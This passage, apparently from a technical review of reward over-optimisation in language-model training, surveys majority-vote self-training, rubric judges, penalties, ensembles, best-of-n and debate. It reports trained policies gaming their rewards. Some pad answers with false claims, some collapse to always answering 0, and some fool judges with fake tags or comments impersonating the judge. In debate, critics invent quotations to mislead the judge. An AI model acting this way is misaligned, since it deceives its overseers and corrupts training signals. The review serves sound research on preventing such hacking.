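This is a useful target because even the untrained policy follows a rubric well when it can read one. The panel scored it 0.75 on the medical prompts with the rubric in view, higher than any trained checkpoint scored without it. Across the four main runs, the gap and the panel's reward had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped closing partway through, but the judge's own reward showed no sign that training should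 stop.

The gap measures progress towards responses that satisfy the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric. The runs with GPT-OSS-120B had a problem that neither the gap nor the judge could reveal. The gap kept closing until the end of those runs, which on its own suggests that training should continue.

### What a stronger judge can't fix

Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B with the original model. With the rubric, the panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

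The cause is probably what the rubrics reward. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that check whether claims are true or whether something unwanted is absent. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the first group to 42.5%, while its score on the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses became much longer and contained more false claims.

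Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of nine facts an answer mentions and one point for making no false claims. An accurate answer with five of the facts earns 6 of the 10 points, while a bloated answer with all nine facts and three false claims earns 9. Even a perfect judge would give these scores, so a better judge can't stop training from favouring the bloated answer. Changing the rubric can, but this is hard because its author can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it could mislead.

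A stronger judge still reduces the total damage. When the panel rated overall quality without the rubric, it scored the medical policy trained against GPT-4o-mini 2.26 points below the original model, and the one trained against GPT-OSS-120B 0.95 points below. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

These comparisons may overstate the decline. The models judging without a rubric had instructions to score conciseness and to prefer a shorter, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. Such a list is close to what the trained policy was wrongly producing. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one policy for each combination of judge and subject, and don't report whether people shared the panel's overall preference. The direction of the result is believable, but its size depends on how heavily one penalises long answers.

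### Majority vote as a reward

Unlike rubric-based training, which brings in criteria from outside the policy, majority-vote training uses only the policy's own answers. The policy writes a group of responses to a problem, and a program extracts the final answer from each. The most common answer becomes the provisional label. Responses that match it get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. After the update, the policy writes new responses and the vote is repeated, so the labels change as the policy does.

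Suppose the right answer is 7, and four responses give 12, 12, 12 and 7. The vote rewards the three wrong responses, so each gets a GRPO advantage of +0.58, and the correct response gets −1.73. With an answer key, the advantages would have been −0.58 and +1.73. When a group contains only two different answers and the majority is wrong, the vote reverses every advantage, as the whole-group flips did in the noise experiments.

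In a large group, the average reward on a problem is the probability of the policy's most common answer. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the policy always gives the same answer, right or wrong, so a policy that answers 0 to everything earns the same reward as one that solves every problem. The method can work at first only because a reasonably good model's common answers are right more often than its rare ones.

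In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority voting as the reward, sampling 32 responses to each of 16 problems per step. They trained on three sets of problems and tested on other problems, taken from mathematics competitions. On two of the sets, training on majority votes did about as well as training on true answers. On the third and hardest, DAPO, with about 17,000 problems, it did as well at first. Accuracy then peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of what training on true answers eventually achieved, and collapsed. At its best, the method roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy on all three sets.

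During the collapse, the reward and the KL divergence jumped while accuracy fell. The policy had started writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer for every problem. The same collapse happened on one of the easier sets when training continued beyond two passes through the data.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a stranger case in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science problems. The model improved briefly, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it was answering 0 to every problem and receiving full reward, though it could still do some of the science. In one response, it correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose had to be dissolved in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, then gave 0 as its final answer. In another, it derived the right formula for the maximum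 speed of a wheel and also answered 0.

In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, majority voting helped only the models with extra mathematical training. Rewarding the policy for its own confidence, measured from its next-token probabilities, led to collapse in every setting. But further training before reinforcement learning could make majority voting work. Llama-3.2-3B improved under majority voting after the researchers fine-tuned it on worked reasoning, and it improved much more if they had first trained it on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning didn't help, which suggests that majority voting is more useful when the model can already reason about the subject.

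### Separating the label from the current policy

One way to stop the policy from raising its reward by changing its own votes is to fix the labels before training. Shafayat and colleagues did this using the untrained model's majority answers. Training was much more stable and reached about the same accuracy.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tried two less rigid arrangements. In one, the policy answers a question and a paraphrase of it, and the majority answer to each version becomes the label for the other. In the other, the votes come from a teacher, a copy of the policy whose weights follow the policy's slowly. The table gives accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on the English part of DAPO:

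| Source of the labels | GSM8K (easier), % | MATH500, % | AIME 2024 (hardest), % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.8 | 72.4 | 3.8 |
| True answers | 87.2 | 86.6 | 24.6 |
| The policy's own votes | 91.7 | 78.6 | 11.3 |
| Votes on a paraphrase | 88.0 | 78.4 | 11.9 |
| Slow teacher's votes | 94.0 | 80.6 | 16.4 |

The paraphrase method was stable on an easier training set but still collapsed on DAPO. The collapse isn't surprising, because a policy that answers 0 to every question also answers 0 to every paraphrase. The teacher method stayed stable. Under it, a policy that suddenly adopts a trick gains no reward until the teacher adopts it too.

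Training on the teacher's votes beat training on the true answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, but this is weaker evidence for the votes than it appears. The untrained model scored 27.8% on GSM8K and 72.4% on the harder MATH500, so it probably lost most of its GSM8K marks for reasons other than the mathematics, such as the format of its answers. Training on the true answers did much better on the harder tests, where the policy had more mathematics to learn.

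A frozen teacher did worse than a slowly changing one, scoring 78.0% on MATH500 and 88.4% on GSM8K. The policy's mistakes can't affect a frozen teacher's labels, but those labels also don't improve when the policy does.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, still take the reward from the current policy but score the reasoning as well as the final answer. At each step of a solution, they check which of the group's final answers the policy gives the highest probability. A response gets a higher reward if its own answer is the most likely one early on and stays so. With this reward, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached 51.2% on a mathematics test, against 51.8% when the reward was based on true answers. The sucrose response should score badly, since its reasoning leads to 68.4. But the reward still comes entirely from the policy's probabilities, so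 reasoning that led consistently to 0 could presumably score well too.

### Why wrong votes can push in the right direction

Majority voting works better as a reward than the equation for a single prompt predicts. On a problem where the majority is wrong, the vote accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones, so Youden's J is negative and the equation predicts that the policy will get worse on that problem. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why this often doesn't happen. Training adds up the updates from many problems and applies the total to one set of weights. With 64 or more problems in a batch, a problem's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that problem.

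In one batch of 256 problems, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of those the researchers could analyse. The combined update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of the 76, because the other problems in the batch had more effect on the update than the wrong label did.

Whether this works depends on how the errors add up. Each wrong label adds an unwanted vector to the update. If N such vectors have length s, and the average cosine between two of them is ρ, then:

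$$\|e_1 + \dots + e_N\|^2 = N s^2 \big(1 + (N-1)\rho\big)$$

The sum of the errors grows only as √N if they point in unrelated directions (ρ = 0), but eventually grows in proportion to N if they share a direction. The useful updates share a direction because better reasoning on one problem tends to help on others.

A larger batch reduces the relative effect of unrelated label errors, but not of errors that push the model in a similar direction. Suppose a fifth of the labels are wrong, every update and error vector has the same length, and the useful updates have an average cosine of 0.02 with each other. Unrelated errors then add up to 18% of the length of the total useful update in a batch of 256 problems, and 6% in a batch of 2,560. If the errors have an average cosine of 0.1 with each other, they add up to about 44% in either batch.

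Wilson and colleagues measured this by storing the gradient of every response and recalculating the update under different rewards. They then estimated the cosine between each update and the true-label one for a very large batch. A value of 1 means the two point the same way, and estimates can slightly exceed 1 by chance. These are the results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model:

| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Cosine with the true-label update |
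|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True labels with random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True labels with flips by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True labels with flips by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.982 |

The flips by length rejected the longest correct responses and accepted the shortest wrong ones. At the same error rate, random flips left the direction of the update unchanged, while flips that followed a rule nearly destroyed it. Majority voting gave a cosine within error of 1 on all five models. The learned reward model's cosine was slightly but measurably below 1, at an angle of about 11 degrees. That error is small for one step, but a larger batch doesn't remove it because the reward model's biases apply to every prompt.

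The benefit also extended to problems outside the training set. The starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling without training would produce. Majority-vote training can therefore improve a model beyond its own initial majority answers.

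### How scattered errors become shared

Wilson and colleagues' result describes single updates, and their training runs lasted about 20 steps. Even in that time, training on true answers helped more than majority-vote training. On MATH-500, the majority answer from 64 responses was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after majority-vote training and 84.5% after training on true answers. The errors from different steps were also slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the true updates. Aligned errors build up over training, but these wouldn't cause a collapse by themselves, because the useful part of the update accumulated faster.

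A collapse requires the errors to become much more alike, as they did in the failed runs. Once a policy tends to answer 0 whenever it is unsure, each wrong vote for 0 strengthens that habit on every other problem. The wrong labels then all push the policy in the same direction, so increasing the batch size cannot cancel their effect.

Hard problems probably start this process. When a policy can solve a problem, its answers cluster around one value, and a default answer has little chance of winning. When it can't, 32 responses might give nearly 30 different answers, and three responses of 0 could win the vote. This is an inference from the experiments, but it fits several of their results. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, collapse came sooner on harder data. Training on only the easiest third of DAPO delayed it, even when they chose those problems by how strongly the votes agreed,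 without true answers. The inference also explains why models already proficient in the subject took longer to collapse.

Wrong labels alone don't seem to be enough to make training fail. Rahman and colleagues replaced some true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer and kept the labels fixed during training. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama models declined once half were wrong. Under majority voting, the labels come from the model's own answers, so a new habit in those answers also changes the labels, which then reinforce the habit.

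The experiments also differ in batch size and training length. Wilson and colleagues used 256 problems per step, well above the 40 to 50 where shared progress began to outweigh the differences between problems in their main model. Shafayat and colleagues used 16, so errors were less likely to cancel within each step, and their runs collapsed only after hundreds of steps. Rahman and colleagues' model had seen each of its 1,024 problems about 31 times by step 500, so the same wrong votes could accumulate. Nobody has varied batch size, repetition and difficulty separately over a long run, so their relative importance is unknown. Much of the favourable evidence also comes from Qwen models, which Wilson and colleagues note can improve even on rewards unrelated to correctness.

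### Keeping other answers available

A different kind of collapse happens on individual problems, when the policy comes to produce only one answer. This can raise accuracy if that answer is right. If it is wrong, the correct answer disappears from the samples and no later check can find it. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how much encouragement a policy needs to keep producing other answers.

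Their simplest model has one problem with n possible answers. The reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and a term of strength c pulls all the answers towards equal probability. If one answer has probability M and the others share the rest equally, the two effects balance when:

$$c = \frac{n}{n-1}\, M(1-M)$$

With ten answers and c = 0.2, this happens at M = 0.24 and M = 0.76. A leading answer that starts above 24% ends up at 76%, and one that starts lower loses its lead. If c is below 0.1, one answer almost always ends up with more than 90% of the probability. M(1 − M) can't exceed 0.25, so if c is above 0.28, no answer can keep a lead. All ten then become equally likely, which prevents collapse but makes the policy useless.

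A more practical method is a bonus for rare answers. If N of the G responses in a group give the same answer, each gets an extra c log(G/N). When seven of eight responses agree, each of the seven gets 1 + c log(8/7), and the dissenting one gets c log 8. The dissenting response gets the higher reward if c log 7 is greater than 1, that is, if c is above 0.51. This assumes the bonus is added before GRPO divides the reward by the group's standard deviation. A bonus added after the division must be two to three times as large, because the division magnifies the reward for agreeing.

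Hwang and Hwang tested the prediction with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 128 mathematics problems. They chose the problems so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, between 66% and 79% of the problems they counted had collapsed onto one answer after 200 steps. When they added a bonus with c = 0.6 before the division, at most 2% had collapsed. Adding the same bonus after the division made almost no difference.

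The bonus kept more correct answers available but made a single response less accurate. At least one of 32 responses was right on 71.0% of problems with the bonus and 56.1% without it. But a single response was right only 36.5% of the time with the bonus, compared with 48.1% without it and 35.4% before training. In the single-problem model, Hwang and Hwang prove that a bonus that treats all answers alike never changes their order, so it can't turn a wrong majority into a right one. Correcting the majority requires information that distinguishes the answers, such as a verifier's verdict or a few revealed solutions.

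They also used a separate model, trained to grade reasoning, to pick the best of 32 responses. Its choice was right on 56.9% of problems with the bonus and 52.6% without it. On responses from the untrained policy, it was right on 60.3%.

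## Reducing over-optimisation without new true labels

Developers can often reduce over-optimisation without collecting new labels. They can keep the policy close to its starting point, combine several reward models, select less greedily among samples, or show the judge a critic's objections. In experiments, these methods have delayed the decline in gold reward and sometimes raised its peak. But they can't supply information that the verifier lacks, and most have a setting that researchers chose using gold rewards.

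### Penalising distance from the starting policy

With the usual KL penalty, training maximises:

$$\text{average of } r(x,y) \; - \; b \, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})$$

In practice, developers subtract b log(π(y | x)/π_init(y | x)) from the reward of each response. With b = 0.1, a response that has become e² (about 7.4) times as likely loses 0.2 points.

Gao and colleagues compared several KL penalty weights with the policy and reward model held fixed. The weight did not change the gold reward at a given KL divergence. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, as if training had stopped sooner. But the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They warn that the result may be sensitive to other training settings.

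If the penalty works like early stopping, it has the same weakness, because choosing the right weight requires knowing where gold reward peaks. When Coste and colleagues trained against a single reward model with noisy labels, they needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate the decline in gold reward, and this sacrificed a significant part of the gain. The penalty for a given change in probability is the same whether the change improves the response or exploits the verifier. And if the proxy's errors have heavy tails, even a tiny KL budget allows enormous proxy rewards with almost no gain in gold reward.

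### A penalty that grows faster for rare responses

Developers usually pick a proxy because it works for ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalises this by calling a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward across the behaviour of some base policy. In the paper's definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. A policy whose true reward has fallen from its peak but still exceeds the base policy's therefore isn't hacking.

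The definition leads to a guarantee based on the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2 = \text{average over the base policy's responses of } \left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^2$$

To see why, measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. Moving from the base policy to π changes the average error by the average of (π/π_base − 1) × error, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this to √χ². Rearranging gives:

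$$\text{true gain} \; \ge \; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, true reward has risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or half a standard deviation. If the policy had to move until χ² was 4 to get the same proxy gain, the bound is −0.25, so true reward may have fallen.

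A chi-squared penalty guards better than a KL penalty against exploits that start out rare. Keeping only the better half of the base policy's responses gives a KL divergence of 0.69 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 1. Raising the share of some worthless kind of response from 0.1% to 10% gives a KL divergence of 0.37 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 9.8. A KL penalty therefore penalises the exploit about half as much as the real improvement, while a chi-squared penalty penalises it nearly ten times as much.

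Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in a language-model task and four simulated environments. In the language-model task, the base policy had a gold reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The chi-squared penalty's advantage is only slight, since the KL results varied between seeds by about twice the difference between the two penalties.

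The gain was much larger in a simulation of insulin dosing, where actions have lasting effects. A policy can give nearly the same dose as the base policy at each step and push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A policy trained with a KL penalty on the choice of dose did no better than the base policy. A chi-squared penalty on how often the policy reached each combination of glucose state and dose closed most of the gap to a policy trained on the true reward. For a single chatbot reply, penalising the choice of action is equivalent to penalising how often each combination of state and action occurs, but the two may differ for agents that take many steps.

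The theoretical penalty weight depends on ρ, which a developer can estimate only by comparing the proxy with true rewards. In the experiments, the researchers tried a range of weights and reported the one with the highest true reward. The guarantee therefore requires some true labels before training, though no more during it.

### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

A penalty on distance also holds back useful learning. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let the policy move freely but steer it away from places where the proxy reward changes abruptly. If two responses are nearly the same and one scores far higher, the proxy is probably wrong about at least one of them, because true quality seldom changes so fast. With J as the average proxy reward, training maximises:

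$$J - \gamma \, \|\nabla J\|^2$$

The gradient ∇J measures how sharply the average reward responds to small changes in the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the penalty's effect, the researchers calculate the gradient, shift the weights slightly along it and calculate it again. In one set-up this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

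They trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K's school-level problems, with either a 1.5-billion-parameter judge or an exact checker. The table gives accuracy on test problems:

| Method | 0.5B policy, model as judge, % | 1.5B policy, model as judge, % | 1.5B policy, exact checker, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 20.7 | 1.9 | 72.9 |
| KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 | 72.4 |
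| Gradient penalty | 41.0 | 67.8 | 75.7 |

Without a penalty, the policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The gradient grew as this began, which could serve as a warning. The experiment shows that the penalty can stop a policy from fooling a weak judge. But the judge could read the true answer to each problem, so the experiment doesn't test training without labels.

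In a test closer to the usual problem, Ackermann and colleagues used a learned reward model to train a 3-billion-parameter policy on general instructions. They measured how often GPT-4.1 nano preferred the policy's responses to reference answers. The win rate was 44.2% without a penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with the gradient penalty. GPT-4.1 nano had also labelled the comparisons used to train the reward model, and the researchers used win rates to decide when to stop each run.

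They also offer an explanation for why replacing the KL reference with the latest policy can help, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. After each replacement the gradient jumped and then shrank, and as it shrank the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses. In a summarisation task, regular replacement raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, but it made no difference to a stronger 1.5-billion-parameter model from another family. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty instead didn't produce the same gain.

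The argument fails if the proxy is wrong over a broad, flat region. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this but say they know of no such proxy. However, the policies that answered 0 to every problem, or put a trigger word in every response, had probably reached such regions, since the gradient is zero when every response earns the same reward. A gradient penalty might stop training from reaching such a region, but it wouldn't help a policy that is already there to leave.

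### Starting from a more conservative policy

Developers often train a policy on a fixed set of comparisons, then continue online, where a reward model scores new responses the policy generates. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that making the first stage conservative made reward hacking worse, although it seems a sensible way to start the online stage from familiar behaviour.

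In one experiment, Qwen3-14B was trained with DPO at three values of b, the weight that keeps the policy near its reference. Each version was then trained online on GSM8K, with the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward. Exact answers were used only to measure accuracy. To measure the damage, the proxy reward and the accuracy were each divided by their starting values, and the gap between them was summed over the steps where the reward was higher. The damage was 31.1 with b = 0.31, 43.0 with b = 1.00 and 145.8 with b = 2.38.

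Their proposed mechanism is that conservative training narrows the range of responses, measured by the entropy of the policy's token probabilities. The reward models disagree more about this narrow range, and online training exploits the disagreement. Disagreement rose with b, from 1.80 to 2.09, but entropy was almost the same in all three policies, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the most conservative policy gained entropy during online training. They also conclude from a proof in the appendix that entropy rises with b, which is the opposite of what their mechanism requires.

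The main result is also weak. Three unrelated numbers fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The gap was negative for most of training and reached about −3 million in the least conservative run, which suggests that the researchers divided by a starting value close to zero. The online penalty was also proportional to b, so the three runs differed in both stages. The study is a reason not to assume that conservative early training protects a policy later, but it doesn't establish that such training does harm.

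### Combining several reward models

The previous remedies leave the score alone and restrict the policy. An ensemble changes the score, by training several reward models and combining their verdicts. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of doing this with k reward models:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_i r_i \qquad \text{uncertainty-weighted} = \text{mean} - \lambda \cdot \text{variance of the } r_i$$

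Suppose five models score one response 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score another 1.8. The first response has the higher mean, 2 against 1.8, because of one high score. The second has the higher worst-case score, 1.8 against 1. The second also has the higher uncertainty-weighted score when λ = 0.5, because the first response's variance of 4 reduces its score from 2 to 0, while the second's stays at 1.8.

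The main ensemble had five reward models with 44 million parameters each, differing only in their random seeds. Under best-of-n, the two cautious scores showed no over-optimisation, while using the mean still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single model. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a weight 20 times as large.

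Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preferences and more varied ensembles. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times to get 25 reward models per task. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more often, including about responses that models with different pretraining scored lower.

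Ensembles of reward models that differed in pretraining worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning. With best-of-n selection on a summarisation task, the chosen summaries beat the original policy's 90% of the time with the first kind of ensemble, 87.3% with the second, and 85.3% with a single reward model. But pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, and the members of these ensembles still shared some errors.

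Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors in the policies' outputs. In the data for training a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries became twice as long and copied twice as much from the original text. When the reward was instead for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

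A cautious score can't detect these errors because it depends on disagreement between the models. Each model's error has a part shared by the whole ensemble and a part of its own. Averaging k models divides the variance of the models' own parts by k, if they are independent, but leaves the shared part unchanged. The variance between the models doesn't include the shared part. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the ensemble grows, training converges on the policy that is best for the shared, biased reward.

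Eisenstein and colleagues suggest why the models share so many errors. Ensembles tend to disagree about borderline cases, where small differences in training matter, but their members may all extrapolate in the same direction on responses far from the training data. Optimisation pushes the policy towards such responses, so an ensemble's agreement becomes less informative as training goes on.

### Selecting less greedily from many samples

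Under best-of-n, a larger n turns up more good responses but also more that the reward model badly overrates. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, express the trade-off as a limit on how much gold reward best-of-n loses compared with an ideal policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is:

$$\text{loss} \; \lesssim \; \frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

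Here ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the starting policy's responses. C measures how rare good responses are, and is 100 if the ideal policy always gives a response that the starting policy gives 1% of the time. As n grows, the first term shrinks and the second increases without limit. The number n determines both how widely the method searches and how much it relies on the reward model.

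Huang and colleagues separate the two with a method they call inference-time pessimism. It draws n responses and gives each a weight of:

$$w = \max\left(0, \; \frac{\text{score} - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

The developer chooses β, and the program sets λ so that the weights average 1. The program then draws new responses, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. Suppose β is 0.2 and four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. Then λ is 0.4 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3. If new responses have the same mix of scores, the method returns a response scoring 1.0 three times out of four and one scoring 0.6 otherwise, whereas best-of-4 always returns the highest-scoring response in its batch.

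The weights correspond to the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. They can raise a response's probability over the starting policy by at most a fixed factor, which depends on β but not on n. Drawing more samples only makes the calculation more precise, whereas under best-of-n a response can become up to n times as likely.

In the worst case, making the reward model 1,000 times more accurate cuts the loss by a factor of about 100 under a perfectly tuned best-of-n, and about 1,000 under the pessimistic method. On GSM8K, accuracy rose and then declined as n grew under best-of-n, but levelled off under the pessimistic method. The theory guarantees that the pessimistic method's accuracy stays above a certain floor, but doesn't rule out a decline as n grows. The best β also depends on C and ε, which a developer won't know without true scores. Huang and colleagues prove that no selection method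 can avoid a loss proportional to √C ε in every case, however many samples it draws.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies gentler forms of best-of-n. One picks among the n responses at random, with probabilities proportional to e raised to a multiple of the score. Another, best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of responses and picks the one with the highest score. It has only one number to tune, and if proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it comes within 0.007 nats of the most efficient trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence.

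Khalaf and colleagues tune it using a theorem that average gold reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. The theorem is stated for any bounded gold reward, and in that form it is false. Suppose gold reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.40 with one sample, 0.61 for best-of-3, 0.10 for best-of-100 and nearly 1 for best-of-10,000, so it changes direction twice. The theorem does hold if gold reward itself rises and then falls as the proxy score increases, which may be true of many averages over prompts. Their tuning algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the peak from a set of responses with both proxy and true scores, so it still needs true labels but uses them efficiently.

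### Training against a critic

In debate, one model proposes a solution, another argues against it, and the judge decides after reading both. The hope is that the judge can recognise a flaw more easily when the critic points it out than find it unaided, so that a weak judge with a strong critic can supervise a strong policy.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, kept frozen. The policy's accuracy started slightly below the judge's 66.7% but soon exceeded it.

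In each round, the policy writes a solution, then plays the critic and writes an objection to a solution. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. Both roles share one set of weights and are trained together. The true answers were used only for measurement, except in a comparison run that trained on them directly.

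| Training reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems, % |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6 |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7 |
| True answers | 77.3 |

Debate closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training with the plain judge and training with true answers. The gain of two points is small, and it is less certain than the statistics suggest because they treat several answers to the same problem as independent. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak with debate as training continued, while it declined with the plain judge. A developer without true answers can't tell when to stop training, so they would probably miss the plain judge's peak of 72.6%.

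Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no quantities, here the judge's verdict and whether the answer is right. With the plain judge, the correlation fell steadily. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its responses contained them. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With debate, the correlation stayed stable for much longer and these tricks didn't become the norm, although the solver still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

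Some of this stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver had learned less by any given step. A run with the plain judge at the same slow pace would show how much this matters.

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a length limit, critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. This left the solver with little to learn from. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised any excess. This kept the game balanced, though at 150 words the critic began to use bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. A short limit also prevents the critic from fully explaining some real errors, which take more than 150 words to explain.

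The critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But objecting earned it more reward, and eventually it almost never conceded. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply to the critique brought accuracy close to that of the stronger judge with an ordinary debate.

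Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and got a more worrying result. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and reward hacking became worse. They suggest that the problems were too easy, since the model could already solve and judge most of them before training. Wells and colleagues had limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Easy problems may be part of the explanation, but Kenton and colleagues saw the same kind of exploitation on harder problems until they limited how much the critic could write. Both experiments suggest that debate can improve the solver while rewarding the critic for misleading the judge.

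Debate also needs a critic that has information the judge lacks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate, without any training, on five pairings of models, using programming problems and visual puzzles. Debate improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on three pairings and gave no benefit on the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Even a well-informed critic may have difficulty convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues used true answers to train a critic to classify solutions, and it learned to do so accurately, but a critic rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly.

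## What the verifier's own verdicts cannot reveal

Researchers used gold rewards to tune most remedies for over-optimisation. Moya and colleagues prove that some help of this kind, from outside the verifier, is necessary. No number of verdicts from one verifier can guarantee that training will reduce accepted errors without also losing correct responses.

The analysis sorts responses into correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. It assumes the verifier accepts every correct response, so every rejected response is wrong. The training reward is the probability of acceptance, p, and the hacked share, q, is the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. A policy whose responses are accepted 90% of the time therefore earns 0.9 whether q is 1% or 99%.

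### When accepted errors crowd out correct responses

The fixed-rate equation can't describe the hacked share because it treats all wrong responses alike. If accepted errors become more common and rejected responses rarer, the hacked share can rise along with the reward.

Let G, H and N stand for correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the direction in the policy's weights that makes the group more likely fastest. Training follows the gradient of p, the combined probability of G and H:

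$$g = p\,[(1-q)\,s_G + q\,s_H]$$

The probabilities of the three groups add up to 1, so g also equals −(1 − p)s_N. Weighting the first expression by 1 − p and the second by p gives:

$$g = p(1-p)\,[(s_G - s_N) + q\,(s_H - s_G)]$$

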